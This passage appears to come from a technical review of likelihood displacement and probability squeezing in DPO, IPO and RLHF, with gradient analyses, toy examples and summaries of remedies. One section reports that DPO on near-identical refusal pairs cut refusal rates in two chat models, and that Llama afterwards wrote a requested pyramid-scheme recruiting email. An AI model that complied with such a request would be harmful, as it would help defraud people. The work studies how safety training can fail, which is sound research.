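An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the condition requires g_r to be longer than g_c and to point in a similar direction. This makes g_c·g_r less than ‖g_r‖². A pair that pushes its chosen response down therefore pushes the rejected one down further, which matches the usual observation. Similarity alone is not enough, since two identical responses have identical gradients and training on them changes nothing.

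Beta and the margin appear only in the common factor, so they affect the speed of the change but not its direction. With separate logits, the bracket for the chosen response is never negative, so its probability always rises. With shared parameters, the condition for the chosen response to fall can become easier to meet as its probability approaches 1, because g_c shrinks toward zero while g_r does not. This may be why Llama's "Yes" fell only after climbing to 0.99.

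The condition is exact only for very small steps of gradient descent. Razin and colleagues ran their experiments with RMSProp, which, like Adam, rescales the step for each parameter and so changes the inner products.

### Why preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

A language model turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Its last layer then computes the logit of each token z as W_z·h, where W_z is the token's unembedding vector. When the chosen response c and the rejected response r are single tokens, a gradient step moves h in the direction W_c − W_r, which changes the logit of every token z in proportion to W_z·(W_c − W_r).

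Suppose the unembeddings are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". The first axis stands for negation, and "Never" is further along it than "No". The training direction is (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1). Adding this to h changes the three logits by −1, −3 and +3, so moving away from "Never" also moves the model toward "Yes". If the probabilities start at 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, they end at 0.13, 0.002 and 0.87.

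The same training step also adds a multiple of h to the chosen token's unembedding and subtracts it from the rejected token's. This raises the chosen logit and lowers the rejected one in proportion to ‖h‖². In the example, ‖h‖² = 5 would be enough to make "No" gain probability. Razin and colleagues prove that if h stays fixed and only the unembeddings change, the chosen token never loses probability. They conclude that the flow of probability to already likely tokens, which others had derived with h fixed, cannot fully explain displacement.

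To see where training pushes h in real models, they split W_c − W_r into a part along the chosen token's unembedding and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles was longer for all six combinations of model and pair. For Gemma-2B trained to prefer "No" over "Never", its length was 3.14, compared with 0.16 for the part along the unembedding. Most of the movement is therefore not toward the chosen token, and it can raise the probability of other tokens. These lengths don't show that the movement is toward "Yes".

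### A similarity score for longer responses

A longer response has a hidden embedding at each position. Let S_c be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and S_r the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) as

CHES = S_c·S_r − ‖S_c‖²

The score has the same form as the gradient condition, with sums of hidden embeddings in place of gradients. The derivation treats the hidden embeddings as free parameters, leaves out the terms that depend on unembeddings, and sets the coefficients of the remaining inner products to one. In the models and datasets tested, a little over 69 percent of these coefficients were positive on average. The score is therefore better for ranking pairs than for predicting whether the probability of a particular chosen response will fall.

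Suppose the chosen response has two tokens with hidden embeddings (1, 0) and (1, 1), which sum to S_c = (2, 1), so ‖S_c‖² = 5. A similar rejected response with embeddings (1, 0) and (2, 1) has S_r = (3, 1), and its CHES is S_r · S_c − ‖S_c‖² = 7 − 5 = 2. A dissimilar one with (0, 1) and (−1, 1) has S_r = (−1, 2) and a CHES of −5. Adding a third token with embedding (1, 1) to the similar rejected response raises its score from 2 to 5, so the score depends on length as well as meaning. A normalized version divides the first term by the product of the two responses' token counts and the second by the square of the chosen response's token count. It gives 0.50 for the two-token rejected response and 0.42 for the three-token one.

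Length also affects CHES in real models. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99 percent of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so a longer rejected response tends to have a higher CHES.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES without normalization, then trained a separate model for one epoch on each of five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest to the highest scores. For all three base models, the chosen responses' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest groups. Two other measures, the edit distance between the responses and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict the falls. They did not compare CHES with the difference in length, which might account for part of CHES's success.

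### Training a chat model to refuse

The refusal experiment uses SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues removed 15 of them and put 85 percent of the rest, about 370, into the training set. They trained two chat models that already refused most such requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it was marked as preferred. If both had the same label, a separate reward model chose the preferred one.

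In more than 70 percent of the pairs, both responses were refusals. For instance, when asked to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two short refusals with nearly the same wording. The preference between them contains no information about whether to refuse.

One epoch of DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops on the test requests were similar. When asked again for the pyramid scheme email, the Llama model wrote it. No training examples rewarded helpfulness over refusal, so the usual tradeoff between the two cannot explain the result.

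The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 59 for the Gemma model and 48 for the Llama model, though the drop varied widely across the three Llama runs. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two non-refusals, and refusal rates dropped in both cases.

How far this carries over to commercial training is uncertain. Razin and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the largest of five candidates at which training remained stable by their criterion, and ten times the peak rate in OLMo's DPO stage. They do not claim that catastrophic displacement is universal, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction following. But a developer who wants to strengthen refusals in a model that already refuses could easily collect pairs like these.

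### Filtering the pairs or adding a supervised loss

Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to keep only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest normalized CHES. Another was to train on all pairs but add a supervised loss, −λ log π(y_c | x), which directly rewards the chosen response. They also replaced the data with human-labeled responses from other models, always pairing a refusal with a non-refusal. The table gives the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability:

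| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59 | −48 |
| DPO with supervised loss | +20 | +29 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −46 | −28 |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +55 | +25 |

The supervised loss kept refusal rates from falling, but filtering raised them more. The chosen responses still lost a lot of probability after filtering, presumably to other refusals, which makes this displacement benign. The log-probability of the chosen responses is a poor measure of harm, since filtering worked better than the supervised loss even though it did worse by this measure.

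The filtered and unfiltered runs also differ in how much training they involve. With 32 pairs per update, an epoch takes about 12 updates on the full training set but only one on the roughly 18 pairs left after filtering. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Pairs with low CHES scores tend to contain one refusal and one non-refusal. A developer could also select such pairs using only the judge's labels, and the reported results don't show whether CHES works better than that.

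The supervised loss has an advantage over a long run that these short experiments could not reveal. With this loss, the chosen response's log-probability changes at the rate

βσ(−βm)(‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r) + λ‖g_c‖²

As the margin m grows, σ(−βm) shrinks toward zero but λ stays the same. With β and λ both at 0.1, as in the Llama run, the chosen response becomes more probable at a margin of 0 if g_c·g_r is less than 3 times ‖g_c‖², and at a margin of 30 if it is less than 22 times ‖g_c‖². For a single pair under gradient descent, the supervised loss becomes more likely to raise the chosen response's probability as training continues, unless the ratio of g_c·g_r to ‖g_c‖² grows as fast as this limit.

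### IPO also displaces

IPO's finite target for the margin does not prevent displacement. Below the target, an IPO step points in the same direction as a DPO step, so the chosen response loses probability under the same condition.

Razin and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment with IPO, and refusal rates fell again. The chosen responses lost 73 units of log-probability in the Gemma model and 66 in the Llama model, somewhat more than under DPO. The researchers set τ to 0.01, which makes the target margin 50. A model that lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 70 units and that of the rejected one by 120 meets this target exactly.

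In the one-word experiments with IPO, when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", its probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01, and after 25 steps the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.50. In the other five configurations, the preferred word's probability fell by between 0.01 and 0.25. Larger values of τ lower the target, and with these the log-probabilities hardly changed. A low target may limit displacement, but only by limiting how much the model learns from the pair.

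### An early effect, not a measured limit

These experiments measure the start of training, with about 12 updates for the refusal models and 16 for the models in the CHES test. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems also describe only the rate of change at a given moment. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes displacement as DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses to zero. A fall over a dozen updates is not evidence of that limit, since the chosen response may recover later. The 1,000-epoch GPT-2 run is more relevant because the chosen responses were still losing probability at the end.

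The one-word runs show that a short run can mislead. When one base model without the initial supervised training was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.99 to nearly zero. By step 25, the probability of the token "certain" with a leading space had risen by 0.93. By step 100, "Sure" had recovered.

The response that gains probability first can differ from the one that gains in the end, even if the training direction never changes. Suppose "Yes" starts at a probability of 0.1 and its logit rises by 3 per unit of training, while another token starts at 10⁻⁶ and its logit rises by 5. "Yes" stays ahead for the first 5.8 units, so a developer who stops after three gets a model that favours "Yes". After that, the other token overtakes it and in the limit takes all the probability, as the highest-scoring response does in the log-linear example.

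A theory of what training converges to therefore can't rule out harm before convergence. Even a proof that all the probability eventually returns to the chosen responses would not apply to a model whose training ends after 12 updates. Stopping early is not always safer, since OLMo-1B assigned more probability to the opposite of the chosen answer after 5 steps than after 100.

### Similar responses and interference between pairs

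Researchers still treat displacement as an open problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue and, like earlier work, links it to pairs with similar responses. Such pairs are easy to find in standard datasets. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) quote one from UltraFeedback. In the chosen response, Dan, "the protagonist", gets a coke out of the cooler. The rejected response is identical except that it omits "the protagonist" and an article.

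They also computed gradients for the UltraFeedback test set, using a Llama-3-8B model before preference training. The inner product g_c·g_r was positive for 71.4 percent of the pairs, so the gradients of the two responses usually point in related directions. But displacement requires the inner product to exceed ‖g_c‖², and they did not report how often that happens. They did find that the inner product was smaller than ‖g_r‖² for 81.7 percent of the pairs. If chosen and rejected gradients have similar lengths overall, only about a fifth of the pairs would lower the probability of their own chosen response at the start of training.

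DPO-Shift reduces the effect of similarity between the chosen and rejected responses by multiplying the rejected response's log-probability ratio by a factor f below 1. For a single pair, the chosen response's probability then falls only if f(g_c·g_r) > ‖g_c‖², which is a harder condition to meet. But the margin between the two responses also grows more slowly, and the model ranks fewer held-out pairs correctly if f is small.

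With f = 0.95, the Llama model's perplexity on chosen responses in the test set was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after ordinary DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so the typical token of a chosen response was about four times as likely as under DPO. Scores on MT-Bench, where another model grades answers to open-ended questions, were similar, at 6.44 with f = 0.95 and 6.51 with DPO. Other values of f gave scores up to 6.74, and f = 0.5 gave 6.12. Much of the displacement under DPO was therefore probably harmless, at least for the abilities that MT-Bench measures.

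Down-weighting the rejected response also does not remove the degenerate limit. At f = 0.95, a model that lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 90 and the rejected response's by 100 still has a positive modified margin of 5. If both drops keep growing in that proportion, the training loss and the chosen response's probability both go to zero.

If most pairs do not at first lower the probability of their own chosen response, much of the early displacement in large datasets must come from other pairs. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. One gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one. It also raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one, but hardly changed that of an unrelated response.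 After one step on a whole batch of pairs, many of the chosen responses became less probable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses in different pairs.

Razin and colleagues derive how such interference works for one-token responses. Suppose "Yes" is preferred over "No" for one prompt, and "Sure" over "Never" for another. If the hidden embeddings of the two prompts have a positive inner product, training on the second prompt also raises "Sure" and lowers "Never" on the first. The effect on "Yes" is proportional to the first prompt's probability of "Never" minus its probability of "Sure". If these are 0.05 and 0.20, the difference is −0.15 and "Yes" loses probability, even though the two preferences don't conflict. In the Persona prompts, all the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive.

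This interference can reinforce itself at first, because the coefficient becomes more negative as "Sure" gains probability on the first prompt. The interference fades once the second pair has a large margin, but "Yes" does not necessarily recover, because its own pair may contribute little to the gradient by then.

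## Several epochs of DPO: the most likely response and the quality of answers

A dozen updates can show only which way probability starts to move. In runs of several epochs, the chosen, rejected and unrelated responses often all become less likely, while the tokens that the model already ranked first gain probability. The quality of the answers tends to improve for a few epochs and then decline. There is only weak evidence that the shift in probability causes this decline.

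### Pushing down a response that is already unlikely

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland introduced the squeezing effect, in which probability shifts to the most likely response when training pushes down an unlikely one. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), develops the explanation, starting with a single choice between tokens in which the hidden embedding is fixed and only the last layer changes. To make token r less likely, a gradient step lowers its logit by 1 − p_r and raises the logit of every other token i by that token's current probability, p_i. Both changes are multiplied by the learning rate and the squared length of the embedding.

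If that product is 1, one training step that pushes down the last, rejected response has the following effect on four responses. In the two right-hand columns, the first three responses start in the same proportions to each other as before, but the rejected one starts at 0.5.

| | Unlikely rejected response: before | After | Likely rejected response: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top response | 0.700 | 0.799 | 0.350 | 0.516 |
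| Second | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.100 | 0.115 |
| Third | 0.099 | 0.062 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Rejected | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.500 | 0.315 |

When the rejected response is unlikely, its probability can fall by only 0.001, yet the probability of the top response rises by 0.099. Almost all of this increase comes from the second and third responses, which were not part of the training example. If the rejected response is likely instead, the other three responses all become more probable.

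For a very small step, the log-probability of an untouched response i changes in proportion to

p_i − (Σ_j p_j² − p_r)

where the sum includes the rejected response. Untouched responses therefore gain if their probability is above the threshold in brackets and lose if it is below. The threshold is 0.539 in the first case and negative in the second. It rises as the distribution becomes more peaked and as the rejected response becomes less likely, which are the two conditions that Ren identifies as making squeezing worse. The most likely of the untouched responses always gains.

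### Why the chosen response does not cancel the effect

DPO pushes the chosen response up while it pushes the rejected one down. If both are single tokens that follow the same prompt, the side effects cancel. Pushing the rejected token down raises each token's logit by that token's probability, p_i, and pushing the chosen token up lowers it by the same amount, so only the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens change. If the third response in the example is the chosen one, a step of the same size raises its probability from 0.099 to 0.230, and the top response falls from 0.700 to 0.599. Ren acknowledges this and credits Razin and colleagues with pointing out that a one-step analysis is not enough.

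Ren answers that real responses have many tokens, and the chosen and rejected responses share their preceding text only up to the first token where they differ. After that, training raises the probability of tokens in one context and lowers the probability of tokens in another, so the side effects no longer cancel exactly.

Ren tested this on a small model that predicts each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and random training sequences. Training only to make sequences more likely flattened the model's distributions. When training also made other sequences of the same length less likely, at the same rate, the distributions became more peaked. Making a sequence more likely raises the probability of the tokens it contains, which vary between examples, whereas making a sequence less likely mostly raises the probability of the token that is already most likely. Real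 preference pairs often share much more text than random sequences do, so the experiment shows that cancellation can fail, but not how often it fails in practice.

### Tracking responses through training

For the main experiments, Ren took 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback and trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. The models had ten epochs of supervised training, followed by DPO. On 500 of the prompts, Ren tracked the log-probabilities of 14 kinds of response, including the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of them, good answers to other prompts, unrelated English sentences, and ungrammatical strings of words.

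During supervised training, rephrasings of the chosen response first became more likely and later less likely, while ungrammatical strings became steadily less likely. Under DPO at the same learning rate, most responses lost probability much faster, including the ungrammatical strings, which resemble neither response in any pair. The chosen responses eventually became less likely too, although each update on their own pair raises their probability.

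To find out where the probability went, Ren measured the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response, given the text up to that point. The sum over all positions rose throughout DPO training, and it also rose when the preceding text was a random string. This sum measures how peaked the next-token distributions are along a given text. It is not the log-probability of anything the model would write, because each most likely token follows the given text instead of the previous most likely token.

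In Ren's account, the chosen response becomes less likely because of the other pairs. Training on its own pair pushes its probability up strongly and down more weakly. Each of the thousands of other rejected responses squeezes it down slightly, and together these squeezes outweigh the upward push. The squeeze grows as the rejected responses become less likely.

The log-probability of the chosen responses may also fall for a reason other than squeezing. Averaged over responses drawn from the reference policy, log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. If the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference policy, any change to the policy during training has to lower their average log-probability. Supervised training on the chosen responses creates this resemblance. *From r to Q* (2024) reports results that fit this explanation.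 On a summarization dataset, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses declined under DPO if supervised training came first. Without it, they showed little trend, and those of the chosen responses stayed above their starting level.

Ren's ten epochs of supervised training would make this effect strong. But the effect does not explain why favourite tokens became more likely or why the probability of ungrammatical strings fell so quickly, so those two observations are the main evidence for squeezing.

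### Making the rejected responses likelier first

If squeezing is worst when the rejected responses are unlikely, a developer could make them more likely before DPO lowers their probability. Ren's "extend" method does this by including both the chosen and the rejected responses in the supervised stage, then running DPO as usual. In the tracking experiments, the probabilities of the other responses then fell more slowly, and confidence in the most likely tokens dropped sharply when DPO began.

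Ren also had ChatGPT and Claude 3 compare answers from models trained with and without the extra data. Each model had two epochs of supervised training and then the same DPO training. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the model with the extra data.

| DPO epochs | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

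The extra data made the model slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards. The size of the improvement depends on the judge, and with Claude 3 as judge there was hardly any difference after two epochs. Both models produced some degenerate answers, such as one that repeatedly thanked the user, and Ren reports that the remedy reduced these "to some extent". Each percentage compares two DPO models at the same epoch, so the table does not show whether either model got better or worse during training. Ren also warns against using the remedy when rejected responses contain harmful material, since the model would first learn to produce it.

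### A replication on Pythia, and a gate

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, repeated the experiment on Pythia-410M with 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH and five to six epochs of DPO. The log-probability of the favourite tokens rose by 5.9, while that of the chosen, rejected and unrelated responses all fell by much more.

They also tested a remedy that acts during DPO. It multiplies the log-ratio of the rejected response by a gate

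g = 1 / (1 + exp(−50(s − 0.10)))

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 when s is 0.2, 0.5 when s is 0.1 and 0.08 when s is 0.05, so DPO mostly stops pushing down responses that are already unlikely. The table shows the changes in log-probability since the supervised stage:

| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
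| DPO after "extend" | −12.2 | −23.3 | −20.3 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 |
| DPO with gate | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |

Ren's remedy did not stop the likelihood of the chosen responses from falling here, but it reduced the drop for unrelated responses by about a quarter. This agrees with Ren's finding that the likelihood of other responses falls more slowly.

The comparison between IPO and the gate is the most informative, because both widened the margin by 8.5. Unrelated responses fell more than five times as far under IPO, so the larger margin does not fully explain their fall. The fall shrinks when training leaves unlikely responses alone, as the squeezing account predicts. The rise of the chosen responses is less informative. With the gate at 0.1, the loss puts ten times as much weight on raising the chosen response as on lowering the rejected one, so it acts much like supervised training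 on the chosen response.

The effect varied greatly between models. On Anthropic-HH, the chosen responses fell by 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B but only by 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. LLaMA-7B's rejected responses fell by only 0.9, so DPO had barely begun to separate the pairs, and the result does not show that LLaMA-7B resists squeezing.

Other work agrees about the conditions but describes the mechanism differently. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model easily distinguishes from good ones. According to the paper, DPO often doesn't scale down the gradients from these responses enough. One reason is that the factor σ(−βm) starts at 0.5 for every pair, even if the rejected response was already very unlikely under the reference policy.

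According to *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), lowering the probability of responses makes the model's errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss is most curved. The paper proposes an optimizer that penalizes this curvature. It treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing, but displacement can also occur without squeezing, when a chosen response loses probability to a similar response that was not previously the most likely, as in the experiments with one-word answers.

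### A toy run in which the least likely responses gain

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network with DPO for 500 epochs on four prompts with ten possible responses each. Four of the responses were chosen, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the data. The probability of the chosen responses rose at first and then fell, while the probability of the two unseen responses increased.

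This looks like squeezing but contradicts it in one respect, because the responses that gained late in training started out as the least likely. Each of the eight responses in the data started at a probability of 0.12, which left only 0.04 for the two unseen ones. The network's shared parameters probably matter more here than the softmax does.

Yan and colleagues attribute the decline in the chosen response's probability to an imbalance between the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities, but this imbalance cannot by itself explain the decline. The derivative for the rejected response is π(y_c)/π(y_r) times as large as the one for the chosen response, and with β below 1 it goes to infinity as π(y_r) goes to zero. However, training adjusts logits, and the effect of a logit on π(y_r) shrinks in proportion to π(y_r), so the two factors cancel. With respect to log-probabilities,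 the derivatives for the chosen and rejected responses are always equal in size.

### Rejected responses from the model itself

A developer can also avoid unlikely rejected responses by sampling the rejected responses from the model being trained (on-policy data). Suppose the model in the four-response example draws the rejected response from its own distribution. Each draw changes logit i by p_i, minus 1 if response i is drawn. Response i is drawn with probability p_i, so the average change in its logit is p_i − p_i = 0. Over many draws, the changes cancel instead of accumulating in favour of the top response.

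*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that if the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy, the DPO gradient is close to that of supervised training on the chosen responses, plus a term that keeps the policy near the reference. The quality of the chosen responses then limits how good the model can become. In practice, developers often sample several responses and reject the worst, so the gradient terms from the rejected responses no longer cancel exactly.

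Yan and colleagues compared the options on two Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters. For on-policy pairs, each model wrote eight solutions to every problem in a mathematics dataset, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. Off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and off-policy rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B. The table gives the share of test solutions to which GPT-4 gave the highest score:

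| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

As the squeezing account predicts, the smaller model improved when the rejected responses were its own, though only slightly in one case, and got worse when they came from another model. For the larger model, however, training entirely on off-policy data gave the second-best result, better than no DPO. Fully on-policy pairs were best for both models, and their rejected responses also lost log-probability most slowly. But responses from different sources differ in more than likelihood. A stronger model may, for instance, learn less from a weak model's mistakes than from its own.

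On-policy data also require a way to judge new responses during training. Ren notes that this is usually a reward model, which DPO was meant to avoid.

### Win rates rise and then fall

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, measured answer quality after every epoch. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion on UltraFeedback, using LoRA adapters, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.1. They then used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to compare each checkpoint's answers with those of the model before DPO on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.

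Every model's win rate under DPO rose during the first few epochs and then dropped substantially. Barla and colleagues call this over-optimization, meaning that the training loss keeps improving without the answers getting better.

The usual defence against overtraining is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. Here that checkpoint did not have the highest win rate, and higher held-out losses went together with better win rates. This is possible because growing margins can raise the held-out loss even while the ranking of held-out pairs improves.

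Barla and colleagues conclude that early stopping is not a solution, because one cannot monitor the quality of generated answers during training. That seems too strong, since they evaluated every checkpoint themselves. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this took about 30 minutes on one GPU, compared with 3.6 hours for an epoch of DPO. A developer can therefore select a checkpoint by win rate, though the choice is only as reliable as the judge model.

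Ren cites an earlier report of over-optimization by Rafailov and colleagues (2024), who found that DPO can get better at distinguishing the two responses while the absolute quality of both declines. The problem was known even earlier in RLHF. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes it as a distribution shift. As the policy changes, it writes responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the scores become unreliable. Offline DPO has no separate reward model, but its preference pairs also stay the same while the policy moves away from them.

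Barla and colleagues make a similar theoretical point. Suppose a dataset has three possible answers to a prompt, which appear with frequencies 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03. The sum of π(y)²/π_data(y) over the answers measures how poorly the data cover a policy π. A policy that always gives the most common answer scores 1/0.93, or about 1.1, and one that always gives the rarest scores 1/0.03, or about 33. Known guarantees for DPO depend on the highest score of any policy, because DPO may overrate an answer that is rare in the data and then favour it.

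The proposed remedy, PEPO, trains several adapters on separate parts of the data. When generating an answer, it scores each token by the lowest probability that any adapter gives it, so an answer gains little if only one adapter gives it too high a probability. PEPO used two adapters for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for the 8-billion one, and its win rates rose and then levelled off. At their best epochs, PEPO won 76 percent of comparisons on Llama and 87 percent on Mistral, while DPO with a supervised loss won 70 and 72 percent.

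The levelling off is partly due to fewer updates per adapter. All methods used the same batch size, so each of PEPO's three adapters gets only a third as many updates per epoch as DPO does. A comparison at equal numbers of updates per adapter would show how much of PEPO's stability comes from combining the adapters.

### Does squeezing cause the decline?

Several findings suggest that it does. Ren's degenerate answers repeat a few phrases, as one would expect from a model that puts too much probability on its most likely tokens, and the "extend" remedy both slowed the loss of probability and improved the answers. Mouiche and Bahi also compared answers from gated and ungated models, using GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 as judges. The gated model won all 32 comparisons, with win rates between 52 and 69 percent. However, the comparisons used only 30 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about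 9 percentage points, and comparisons that share prompts are not independent.

Barla and colleagues report using greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. This counts against squeezing as the whole explanation. If training only made that token more likely at the expense of all others, the answers would stay the same. The win rate can fall only if different tokens become the most likely. Squeezing might contribute to this indirectly, because an update in one context changes the distributions in others, and in Ren's small model the most likely token can change during training.

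In other experiments, too, the quality of answers and the probability of the chosen responses did not change together. In the replication on Pythia, the probability of the chosen responses fell as much with "extend" as without it, although Ren found that "extend" improved the answers. DPO-Shift kept the chosen responses much more likely than ordinary DPO did but hardly changed the benchmark score.

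Win rates could also rise and fall without any squeezing if the data covered possible answers poorly. DPO would first learn preferences that hold generally, and later exploit errors about answers that the data rarely contain. To separate the explanations, one could train models with and without the gate and compare, at equal margins, their win rates against the starting model and the entropy of their next-token distributions on their own answers. If win rates fell equally for both models while only the ungated one lost entropy, squeezing would be a side effect.

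### How far a few epochs are from the limit

Yan and colleagues describe a single epoch as typical for DPO, and the OLMo developers used three. Neither number of epochs brings a model close to the predicted limit, where the factor that scales the gradient would be zero. In the replication on Pythia-410M, the average factor had fallen by 44 percent after 4,500 training examples, from 0.5 to about 0.28. For LLaMA-7B it had fallen by only 4 percent.

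The outputs are also far from deterministic. The gain of 5.9 in the log-probability of Pythia's most likely tokens is a sum over a whole response. If a response has 100 tokens and the most likely token at each position starts with a probability of 0.60, this gain raises that probability to about 0.64, compared with 1 for a deterministic model.

Barla and colleagues trained for more epochs than usual, so their models may have moved further toward the limit. But win rates peaked after a few epochs, so quality began to decline early in training, when many pairs probably still had sizeable gradients. Predictions about the limit are of little use for working out when that decline begins. A longer run might not continue the same trend either, because the pairs that dominate the gradient change during training.

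## Training against a reward model: a finite but sharp target

DPO has no finite optimum on separable pairs, so a longer run keeps widening the margins. RLHF with a fixed, finite reward and a KL penalty has exactly one optimal policy, and a longer run should bring the model closer to it. But that policy can be almost deterministic, in which case the model loses variety as it approaches the optimum.

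### Where the margin settles

In the closed-form optimum, the normalizing sum cancels from the ratio between two responses to the same prompt. Taking logarithms and subtracting the reference policy's gap leaves

m* = [r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)] / β

A reward difference of 1 at β = 0.1 gives a margin of 10, which multiplies the reference odds by about 22,000.

For two responses with separate logits, gradient ascent on the RLHF objective gives

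dm/dt = π_c(1 − π_c)(Δr − βm)

where π_c is the chosen response's probability, Δr is the reward difference and t is again 2η times the number of steps. The margin grows below Δr/β and shrinks above it. Xu and colleagues therefore group penalized reinforcement learning with IPO, whose margin also has a finite target.

The factor π_c(1 − π_c), which IPO's equation lacks, becomes tiny once the policy is confident, so the margin approaches its target slowly. Starting from even odds with a target of 10, the margin reaches 5 at t ≈ 270 but 9 only at t ≈ 48,000. Without the KL penalty, it would be 10.8 by then and keep growing like log t, so we might not be able to tell, even from a long run, whether the margin has a limit.

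*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response that the reference policy allows keeps some probability at the optimum. This is true if collapse means a probability of exactly zero, but in practice a response with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ won't be sampled either.

### A 60/40 preference under weaker and weaker penalties

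Suppose a fraction p of raters prefers one of two responses. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that the optimal policy gives that response a probability proportional to π_ref · p^(1/β). With equal reference probabilities and a 60/40 split, the favoured response gets 60 percent at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the odds of 1.5 become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the favoured response gets 98 percent. The table gives the probability of the less popular response:

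| Raters' preference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.018 |
| 60/40 | 0.40 | 0.017 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 80/20 | 0.20 | 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ |

Slocum and colleagues report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. These values mean little unless the reward scale is known, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The table assumes rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale, and a developer who rescales the reward model's output gets a different exponent for the same β.

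Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the model practically ignores minority preferences. They stress that this can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Even at β = 1, the optimal policy reproduces those preferences only if the reference policy is neutral. If 60 percent of people prefer a response but the reference policy gives it a probability of 0.10, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives it only 0.14.

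Sharpening is not always harmful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37 percent of comparisons in HH-RLHF and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. When disagreement is random error, a sharp policy acts like a majority vote.

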